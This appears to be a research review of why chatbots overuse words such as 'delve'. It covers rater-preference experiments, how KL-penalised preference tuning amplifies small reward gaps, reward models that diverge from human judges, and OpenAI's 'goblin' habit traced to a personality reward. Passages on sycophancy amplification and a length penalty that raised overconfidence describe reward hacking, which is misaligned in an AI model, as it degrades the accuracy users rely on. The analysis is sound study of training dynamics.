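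They recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant saw five of the 30 pairs, mixed with ten control pairs, in which neither version had focal words, and a few checks on attention and English. Many people failed the checks or answered too quickly to have read the texts, so only 607 of the roughly 1,000 choices on the 30 pairs were usable, or about 20 per pair.

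Overall, participants slightly favoured the versions without focal words, but a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time if there were no real preference (p = 0.174), so chance could easily explain it. This preference came from the 15 pairs with "delve" in the first sentence, where about 58% of choices went to the version without focal words (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, about 52% went to the version with them, which chance could also easily explain (p = 0.651). Juzek and Ward had planned to analyse all 30 pairs together, so the result for "delve" is only suggestive.

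They suspect that some participants had learned to distrust "delve". This is plausible, because the experiment used a word list drawn from May 2024 PubMed data, so it took place after the argument on X had made the word notorious. Annotators who compared answers in 2022 had no reason to associate "delve" with a chatbot, so they might have chosen quite differently. Nobody can now repeat the experiment with people who have never heard of ChatGPT's vocabulary.

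Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words also made some abstracts worse. In a pair about blood pressure after spinal cord injury, the version with focal words ends with the claim that the findings "surpass previous knowledge". The other version ends with a point about preventing further damage. A rater could easily prefer the second for its content. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this problem and say they would create the pairs differently in future.

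The sample was also too small to detect a slight preference. If the true figure were 52.4%, the result of the researchers' next experiment, they would have needed about 3,400 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2024 experiment therefore does not support the rater-preference explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it.

### Scoring a text by its words

In the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward let the chatbot choose its own words. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and Llama 3.2 Instruct then wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. They kept only abstracts of 90 to 110 words and, because of the backlash against "delve", discarded those containing any of the 21 focal words, which left 8,710.

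They then scored each abstract by how many words it contained from their list of 814 that Instruct uses more than Base. Each word's score is its percentage increase between the two models, divided by 1,000:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w)

Here f_I(w) and f_B(w) are the word's occurrences per million in Instruct's and Base's text. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores, counting repeats. "Revolutionize", which Instruct used 1,160% more often than Base, adds 1.16 each time it appears, while "of", which Instruct used 2% more often, adds 0.002.

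For each of the 50 papers, the researchers paired the highest-scoring version of the abstract with the lowest-scoring one. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences, substituting a couple to match the lengths. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7, with lengths of 105 and 104 words.

A few rare words strongly influence these scores. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3, more than the average total for a richer version, and that figure is based on about one appearance of the word in Base's text. "Radar" adds 2.6, though raters presumably have no special liking for it. Juzek and Ward expect such words to hide a real preference rather than create a false one, which is probably right. But they selected the pairs with the largest differences, so the words with the most inflated scores also affected which pairs people saw.

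The experiment also measured preference only for the less notorious words that Llama uses more after post-training, because the researchers had removed every abstract containing "delves", "intricate" or "underscores". Only the 2024 experiment tested the focal words directly, and it found no preference for them.

### A preference of 52.4%

This time Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators. Participants could come from any of 29 countries where English is an official or widely used language, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines. Their average age was 30, and about 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers asked each person to judge 20 of the 30 pairs, plus five test items.

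The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants: 158 for failing items with an instruction to click the left button, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too little. The remaining 213 people gave 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

Raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward compared this with an even split using a chi-square test (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01) and concluded that people systematically prefer such texts.

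The chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but they concern only 30 pairs. If the richer version in one pair happens to explain the study more clearly, most of the 135 people who rate that pair may choose it, whatever they think of its vocabulary. The test counts those 135 choices as 135 pieces of evidence about the words, although they are closer to one.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the average preference while allowing for differences between pairs and between participants. It gave the same average, 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2 and a p-value below 0.001. A z-value is the distance between an estimate and some reference value, measured in standard errors. The reference value here is zero, so the test shows only that people sometimes chose the richer version. To find out whether they preferred it, the comparison should be with one half:

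standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

z against one half = (0.524 − 0.500) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%, so the data are compatible with either no preference or one twice as large as the estimate.

The two tests differ so much because the preference varies widely between pairs. Juzek and Ward report a variance between pairs of 0.006, which they describe as low. Its square root is 0.077, so the preference in a typical pair is nearly eight percentage points above or below the average, about three times the size of the effect. With that much variation, people would favour the plainer version in more than a third of pairs.

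Recruiting more raters for the same 30 pairs would therefore help very little. A study would need about 150 pairs and 7,500 ratings to have an 80% chance of confirming a preference of 52.4%.

The chi-square result supports a narrower conclusion, that people like these participants prefer the richer versions of these particular abstracts. The rater-preference explanation requires the preference to hold across topics, because real annotators compare answers about all kinds of things. The best available estimate of that broader preference is 52.4%, but it is not established.

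### The trouble with "nuanced"

If the words themselves attract raters, pairs with a larger difference in score should produce a stronger preference. The largest differences were in pairs whose richer version contained "nuanced", but people chose the richer version in those pairs only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the rest. (Judging from these averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.) The table combines the results of both experiments.

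| Experiment | Pairs | Chose the version with more of the words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, India | 15 with "delve" in the first sentence | 42% | 0.023 |
| 2024, India | 15 others | 52% | 0.651 |
| 2025, Global South | All 30 | 52.4% | Below 0.01 (chi-square); about 0.13 (mixed model, against one half) |
| 2025, Global South | With "nuanced" | 46.6% | Not reported |
| 2025, Global South | Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | Not reported |

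Juzek and Ward suggest that participants noticed "nuanced" and were put off by it, as they may have been by "delve". If so, people mildly prefer the inconspicuous words and reject the ones they recognise. A rough calculation suggests that the 54.5% for the other pairs would be significant even after allowing for differences between pairs. But the researchers noticed the role of "nuanced" only after seeing the results, and removing pairs that contradict a hypothesis usually makes the remaining pairs seem to support it more strongly. Juzek and Ward say more data are needed.

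The words may also have had little to do with people's choices. The two versions of each abstract were the extremes from a set of up to 500, and could differ in sentence structure, emphasis or clarity as well as vocabulary. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no obvious pattern in these other differences, but they cannot rule one out. The pairs with "nuanced" are closer to a test of one word, because that word may account for most of the difference in score. In those pairs, people preferred the version without it.

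A cleaner experiment would compare two abstracts that differ in only one word or phrase, such as "delves into" and "examines". The preference would probably be even smaller than 52.4%, because the 2025 experiment deliberately exaggerated the difference between versions. Such a small preference could still matter if the reward model and the optimisation enlarge it enough.

### Where the raters came from

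Neither experiment can separate the dialect explanation from the rater-preference explanation, because neither included British or American participants. If the 52.4% preference is real, people in Africa and Southeast Asia might prefer the versions richer in these words because the words are familiar from their own English, or just as easily for reasons that apply to anyone choosing between two dense abstracts.

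Giving the same pairs to Americans would help to decide between the rater-preference and dialect explanations. A similar figure would favour rater preference, and an even split would favour dialect. Comparing Nigerians with other Africans would also be useful, since the dialect explanation is usually about Nigerian English. A single average for everyone from Nigeria to the Philippines may hide differences between countries.

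### Skimming and the sound of quality

Juzek and Ward's main suggestion is that raters skim and use vocabulary as a shortcut. There is now good evidence that raters skim. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 native English speakers read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers before choosing the more helpful one. Participants moved the mouse over blurred text to make it readable, which showed the researchers what they had read and for how long.

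Participants often decided before reading to the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end of each, and rarely skipped the opening words. If first impressions matter this much, an opening phrase such as "This study delves into" is well placed to influence a rater, although in the 2024 experiment the influence seems to have been negative.

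The study does not show that people relied on vocabulary. They may have stopped reading because they had already seen enough of the content to decide. De Langis and colleagues also found that people who agreed on an answer had read about as much of the text as people who disagreed, so skimming did not obviously make their judgements worse. The researchers recorded how long people spent on each word. One participant dwelt on the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the answer that contained it. The same data could be used to test directly whether words like "intricate" hold a reader's attention.

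Juzek and Ward point out that many readers treat a fluent style as a sign of good content. They cite Wu and Aji, who found that human evaluators gave more weight to style than to substance. Juzek and Ward doubt that annotators compared much scientific prose. They think it more likely that annotators rewarded academic-sounding answers in general, and that the chatbot then wrote scientific abstracts in the same style.

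This overlaps with the dialect explanation. The Kenyan pupils Marcus Olang describes learned that "wow words" earn marks, so they might well associate them with quality when they later judge chatbot answers. The preference would then come from schooling in a particular country, even though the annotators did not use the words much themselves.

The 2025 experiment may have missed part of any effect of skimming, because the researchers excluded people who ignored the planted instructions or answered very quickly, and these were the people most likely to have relied on shortcuts. The exclusions were reasonable, since people who click at random only add noise. The speed limit was also lenient. It allowed participants to spend as little as about 15 seconds on a pair totalling 1,500 characters, whereas people in de Langis and colleagues' study, slowed by the mouse, would have needed more than a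 minute. Even so, participants earned about $15 an hour, and Juzek and Ward note that they could not ethically reproduce the pay and pressure that many annotators face.

An experiment could vary time pressure by giving some raters ten seconds per pair of answers and others as long as they like. If raters use vocabulary as a shortcut for judging answers, the hurried raters should show a stronger preference for these words. If raters prefer the words because they know them from a regional dialect, there is less reason to expect a difference.

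Age is another possible explanation, since young annotators may have passed on a change already under way in English. Participants in both experiments averaged about 30 years old, with a standard deviation of about ten years, so the researchers could compare younger and older raters in their existing data. But an effect this small would be hard to detect in either group alone. Comparing age groups within one country would be more informative because it would hold dialect roughly constant.

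### A taste for typical text

Raters' preference for typical text has much stronger statistical support. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, and calls this typicality bias. The bias would follow from well-known findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read statements as truer.

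They represent the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, an open dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds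 of being rated more helpful.

Zhang and colleagues then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more typical one. The ranges below cover five base models.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was more typical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
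| Skywork | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

These figures are mostly larger than Juzek and Ward's 52.4%, but some of the effect may be a preference for better writing. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, and a muddled answer is usually both less likely under a base model and less helpful. The researchers could not match the answers in the four other datasets even for correctness.

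Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, seems to work against "delves". Base models give the word a low probability. In the running example, "examines" is 50 times as likely as "delves", a difference of 3.9 in natural log-probability. Averaged over a 100-token answer, with α at 0.57, this would lower the chance that a rater chooses the "delves" version by about half a percentage point. A rater who takes learned words as a sign of quality would instead lean towards "delves".

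Typicality bias could still account for uncommon verbs like "delve" if the stock academic phrases that contain them are typical as a whole. After "This study delves", for example, the words "into the" are very easy to predict. But Llama's base models were about equally uncertain over ChatGPT's abstracts and human ones, so there is no sign that ChatGPT's scientific prose is especially typical. Typicality bias better explains why chatbots repeat the same jokes than why they favour uncommon verbs. Juzek and Ward have published their 30 pairs, so the most direct check would be to calculate the probability of each version.

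### Do models used as judges share the taste?

GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback favoured typical answers about as much as people's choices did in HelpSteer2. Post-training could have taught models this preference while making their own writing more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this effect in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training write very short stories and judge pairs of stories written by the other family.

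Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable stories. To a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than stories from their base model, and for Zephyr the figure was 24% to 25%. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so the true change could be larger. The researchers put the upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

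OLMo-2's base model already preferred the more predictable story by about two points on an average pair, so human raters aren't needed to explain OLMo-2's small preference. Zephyr's base model showed no such preference. The results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of writing. Each pair also combined stories from different stages of training, which makes it hard to separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

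Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and failed. When they made stories less predictable, some stopped making sense. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. The test was very small, but it supports the suspicion that part of the typicality bias in Zhang and colleagues' data is a reasonable preference for coherent text.

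The study did not count words, but it suggests that a model can write in a certain style without preferring that style as a judge. A chatbot's overuse of "delves" therefore does not prove that it would prefer other writers' answers containing the word.

### Counts from real preference data

Several public preference datasets record which answers raters chose and which they rejected, so researchers could also use a simple program to count how often "delve" or "intricate" appears in each group. No study appears to have published such counts. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected answers by length, toxicity, refusals and tone. It finds only small differences, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

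The closest evidence concerns jargon, meaning needless technical terms such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about healthy blood pressure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as human choices, but Zhang and colleagues class the dataset as a hybrid, so models may have made some of them. "Delves" is not a technical term, though it and jargon may both make a text sound expert.

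Answers with jargon may also have been better in other ways. To isolate the effect of jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues created 100 pairs of answers meant to differ only in how much jargon they contained, and had people in Britain and the United States judge them. Among these raters, the link between jargon and preference was weaker than in the Skywork data. Juzek and Ward's experiments lacked a British and American group, and these raters are the closest substitute, but nobody has given the same pairs to raters in Africa or Asia.

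Counting only "delve" would require a very large dataset. If a chatbot uses it 31 times per million words, as Llama 2 did in Chooi's data, it appears in about one in 230 answers of 140 words. Only pairs where exactly one answer contains the word are informative, so detecting a preference of 52.4% would take nearly 400,000 pairs. HelpSteer has about 28,000. Counting all 814 of Juzek and Ward's words together would be far more practical, because the two answers in almost every pair would contain different numbers of them. The answers would have to come from a model that already used the words fairly often.

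## How a reward model turns a slight preference into a habit

Raters in Juzek and Ward's second experiment chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. A chatbot that only matched this preference would use such words slightly more than before. But preference tuning trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, so a small difference in score can greatly change which words it uses.

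### From a choice rate to a multiplier

Rafailov and colleagues set out the two formulas needed to estimate the effect. One is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn choices into scores. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

or, written as a gap in log-odds,

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

A choice rate of 52.4% gives a gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096.

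The other formula describes the goal of the chatbot's training, which is to maximise reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one:

average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_start(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y, π_start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two models are identical.

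At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This is true only if r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_start(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. When we compare two answers, Z cancels out:

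new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) = old odds × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β magnifies the preference. At a choice rate of 52.4%, the raters' odds are 1.10 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the chatbot's odds by 2.6. With β at 0.05, it raises them to the twentieth power, which multiplies the chatbot's odds by 6.8. The odds grow like money earning 10% compound interest for ten or twenty years. The table shows the factor for several choice rates.

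| Raters' choice rate | Reward gap | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 1.22 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 62% | 0.490 | 1.63 | 134 | About 18,000 |

In the running example, the fine-tuned model wrote "delves" after "This study" 2 times in 1,000. If the word raised an answer's reward by 0.096 over any alternative, the optimal model would write it about 5 times in 1,000 with β at 0.1, and about 14 times with β at 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to DPO.

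With no penalty, even the smallest preference among raters would decide every answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. A chatbot that only maximises reward should give the first answer every time. They call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse, because the minority's preference disappears from the output. If β, the weight of the penalty, is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot gives them in the same proportions as the raters' preferences, 51 to 49. Any lower β exaggerates the majority's preference.

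The result also depends on the starting model, because training multiplies the old odds. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however much raters would like it. A rare word can become much more common and still be rare.

### How far the arithmetic applies to "delve"

In Juzek and Ward's 2024 data, the four forms of "delve" appeared about 127 times as often in ChatGPT's text as in PubMed abstracts. With β at 0.1, preference tuning would produce a rise of that size only if raters preferred the word about 62% of the time. Neither rater experiment found a preference anywhere near that strong.

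With a weaker penalty, such as a β of 0.02, a choice rate of 52.4% would be enough for a 122-fold rise. Xiao and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but two of the 2026 papers discussed below used 0.05 and 0.02. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. OpenAI has not published enough about ChatGPT's training for anyone to calculate the actual increase.

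These figures therefore illustrate how the mechanism works and are not an estimate of what happened to "delve". The measured preference was also between whole abstracts, which differed in many words. If ten words contributed equally to the gap of 0.096, each would account for about 0.01, and training with β at 0.1 would make each only 10% more common. In that case, a slight preference for a learned style could make the style noticeably more common without making any single word a habit.

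The 52.4% is uncertain, and magnifying the preference also magnifies the error in measuring it. With β at 0.1, the confidence interval translates to anything from a fall of a third to a ninefold rise.

The formula also assumes that training finds the best possible chatbot, but developers train for a limited number of steps and often stop early on purpose. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because training still moves toward the same target.

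However, developers can repeat the procedure, using each trained chatbot as the next starting model. The penalty then limits the drift in each round but not the total. The factors multiply, so five rounds at a factor of 2.6 each give a total factor of about 120. That assumes the raters' preference stays the same throughout, which is doubtful for a word that people learn to recognise.

### Which features become more common

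The direction of the change is easier to establish than its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how chatbots learn to agree with users' mistakes, but their main theorem covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks, including the word "delves". They proved that training makes the feature more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's answers with the feature than among those without it.

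If the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards. The reason for the higher scores doesn't matter, so "delves" could spread along with length or good organisation.

If the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. A word could then spread because it appears in some of these answers, even if most answers that contain it score below average. Counting how often raters prefer "delves" would miss this. It would also miss the opposite case, in which answers with the word win most comparisons narrowly but lose a few so badly that their average reward is lower than that of answers without it.

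Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the chosen one agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

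This selection method supports the prediction that optimisation strengthens any tendency already in the rewards, though it is not the same as training. In the theory, optimisation can magnify a preference but cannot create one, so if raters are indifferent to "delves" and the chatbot still learns to overuse it, something in the reward must favour the word.

Collecting more comparisons would not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the raters' biases, and that these effects persist however much preference data developers collect. More data would reduce random errors in the reward model, but it would not remove a real 52.4% preference or the exponent that magnifies it.

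### Reward models that disagree with people

The calculation so far assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models do this, using five features that chatbots are known to overuse: length, list formatting (which the researchers call "structure"), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to add more of the feature. A second rewrite then removed the feature. They compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing either with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Four open reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it by majority vote.

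The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. Disagreement on structure was low because people usually preferred the version with a list, and the models scored that version higher 89.5% of the time.

A disagreement rate above 50% is worse than chance, but part of it arises because the researchers recorded which answer scored higher, not by how much. Suppose that people prefer jargon 54.4% of the time, as they did in the data used to train these reward models. A faithful reward model would give jargon a bonus of 0.18, so it would always choose the jargon when two answers were otherwise identical. If the judges' choices varied at random around 54.4%, a majority of three would choose the jargon only 57% of the time. The faithful model would therefore disagree with the majority on 43% of the pairs.

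Judges could also declare a tie, which the reward model cannot do, and the published formula counts anything short of a majority for the altered answer as a vote against it. The gap between 43% and "more than 50%" is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration than it appears.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. On average, people slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded. Counting winners instead of scores cannot explain the opposite signs.

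Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the reward models' preferences to their training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was marked as preferred 65.5% of the time, a stronger skew than for jargon. They argue that reward models learn such skews as shortcuts and then rely on them too heavily. The results for jargon fit this explanation. However, the people who judged the altered answers were probably not the ones who labeled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between the two groups of people. The study also did not report the sizes of the reward gaps, which determine how much a chatbot's writing changes.

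The researchers tried to correct this by training the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the favoured feature, such as jargon, loses. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which stayed rejected. After this extra training, the models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by four or five points for structure and flattery, which the models had not favoured too much before. The models' general accuracy on a standard test hardly changed.

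A developer could use the same method against "delve" by writing the word into rejected answers. The developer would have to know in advance which words to target. The results for structure and flattery also show that an unneeded correction can make matters worse.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of the next word. It therefore starts with everything its base model learned about words, and some of this seems to survive training on raters' choices.

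In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

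Of the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had an average of five about relationships and none about personal achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The original language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings, the difference persisted.

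The two reward models learned from the same choices, so raters cannot be responsible for the difference between them. This is the clearest evidence that a reward model can favour particular words for reasons unrelated to its raters. However, the test used one-word answers to questions about values, and "Love" and "Freedom" are both answers that many people would give. No one yet knows whether a base model can pass on a preference for one verb over another in a scientific summary.

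Other work suggests that inherited preferences would usually count against "delves". *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. Positive words are also more frequent, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the pattern held in two of the ten models for questions about the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. To the extent that the pattern is real, a rare verb like "delves" starts at a disadvantage.

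But developers often build the reward model from the chatbot's fine-tuned version rather than an ordinary base model, as Rafailov and colleagues note. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they were built on, even after accounting for their training data. If fine-tuning has already made "delves" more common, a reward model built from that version may also score the word slightly higher. The annotators' example answers could then influence the rewards even if no rater preferred the word. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with these words.

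### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

When an unwanted feature is penalised, the optimisation may reach a high score another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama chatbot against a reward model known to favour long answers, and subtracted a fixed amount from the score for every 100 tokens. They compared two sizes of penalty with no penalty, and repeated each run four times.

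The larger length penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

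Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that qualifications such as "I am not certain, but" add length, so a chatbot trained to be brief may drop them whether or not the reward model favours confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recognise the connection, and note that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that hedge less. In either case, a developer who measured only length would have counted the correction as a success.

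They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the chatbot writes after training. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none came with enough evidence to show which kind of correction it was. The same is true of Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy, since they tested the corrected reward models but did not train a chatbot on them.

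This suggests that a penalty on "delve" could make a similar word more common. If the reward model favours a scholarly tone, a chatbot penalised for "delves into" can produce the same tone with "underscores". An experiment like the one on length could test this by penalising one focal word and counting the other 20.

### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

A reward model could therefore create a verbal habit. In the best documented case of this happening, OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often and traced particular words to a particular reward.

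The first signs came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming.

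A rise of 175% multiplies the rate by 2.75. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, a reward gap of about 0.1 would be enough to cause it, which is the gap a 52.5% preference among raters would produce. OpenAI has not published the actual gap or the strength of its penalty, but a preference too slight to notice in individual answers could explain an increase of this size.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged almost 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

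The instructions for this personality specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would use playful language to undercut pretension. The published portion doesn't mention any creatures. Playful instructions might produce a few goblins by themselves, but they would not explain why the number of goblins grew from one model to the next.

OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt these personalities. With the help of Codex, its coding tool, the team compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. They then checked how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

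The post doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. If the words had no effect on the signal, a result at least that high would occur only about 1% of the time. The team had several signals to choose from, so one was bound to look the most suspicious. But this one was also designed for the personality in which most of the goblins appeared, so the two findings together are unlikely to be a coincidence.

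### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked the words throughout training, with and without those instructions. The rates rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though the rate without the instructions started much lower.

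OpenAI gives two reasons. A model uses the same network for every style, so what it learns in one setting can affect the others. The other reason is a loop through the training data:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded answers contain goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training.
3. Some of those answers become example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
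4. The next model imitates them, and so starts out with more goblins than the last one did.

This loop removes the main safeguard against drift. Reinforcement learning penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, but if the starting point already contains the habit, the penalty helps to preserve it. Once the example answers mention goblins, the model can keep mentioning them without being rewarded for it.

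OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A further search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were also common, but most mentions of them were there for good reason.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. The Nerdy personality was never available to users in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

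The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the loop, but the faulty reward may also have been part of that model's training, so the loop's effect cannot be separated from the reward's direct effect. OpenAI has not described an experiment comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward, or with and without the contaminated examples.

As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex not to mention the creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users turn the instruction off.

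### An outside test with smaller models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "Goblin". They trained a separate copy of each model for each of 15 instructions, and every training example for a copy began with its instruction. They then measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under its own instruction and under others.

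How far the habit spread depended heavily on the instruction in the training examples. When the examples began with "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that instruction and 50.5% under others. When they began with an instruction to be a playful mentor, the habit mostly stayed with that instruction, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest. The researchers attribute the difference to how close each instruction is to the model's default character, since training that changes the default affects every other character, while training in an unusual role mainly affects that role.

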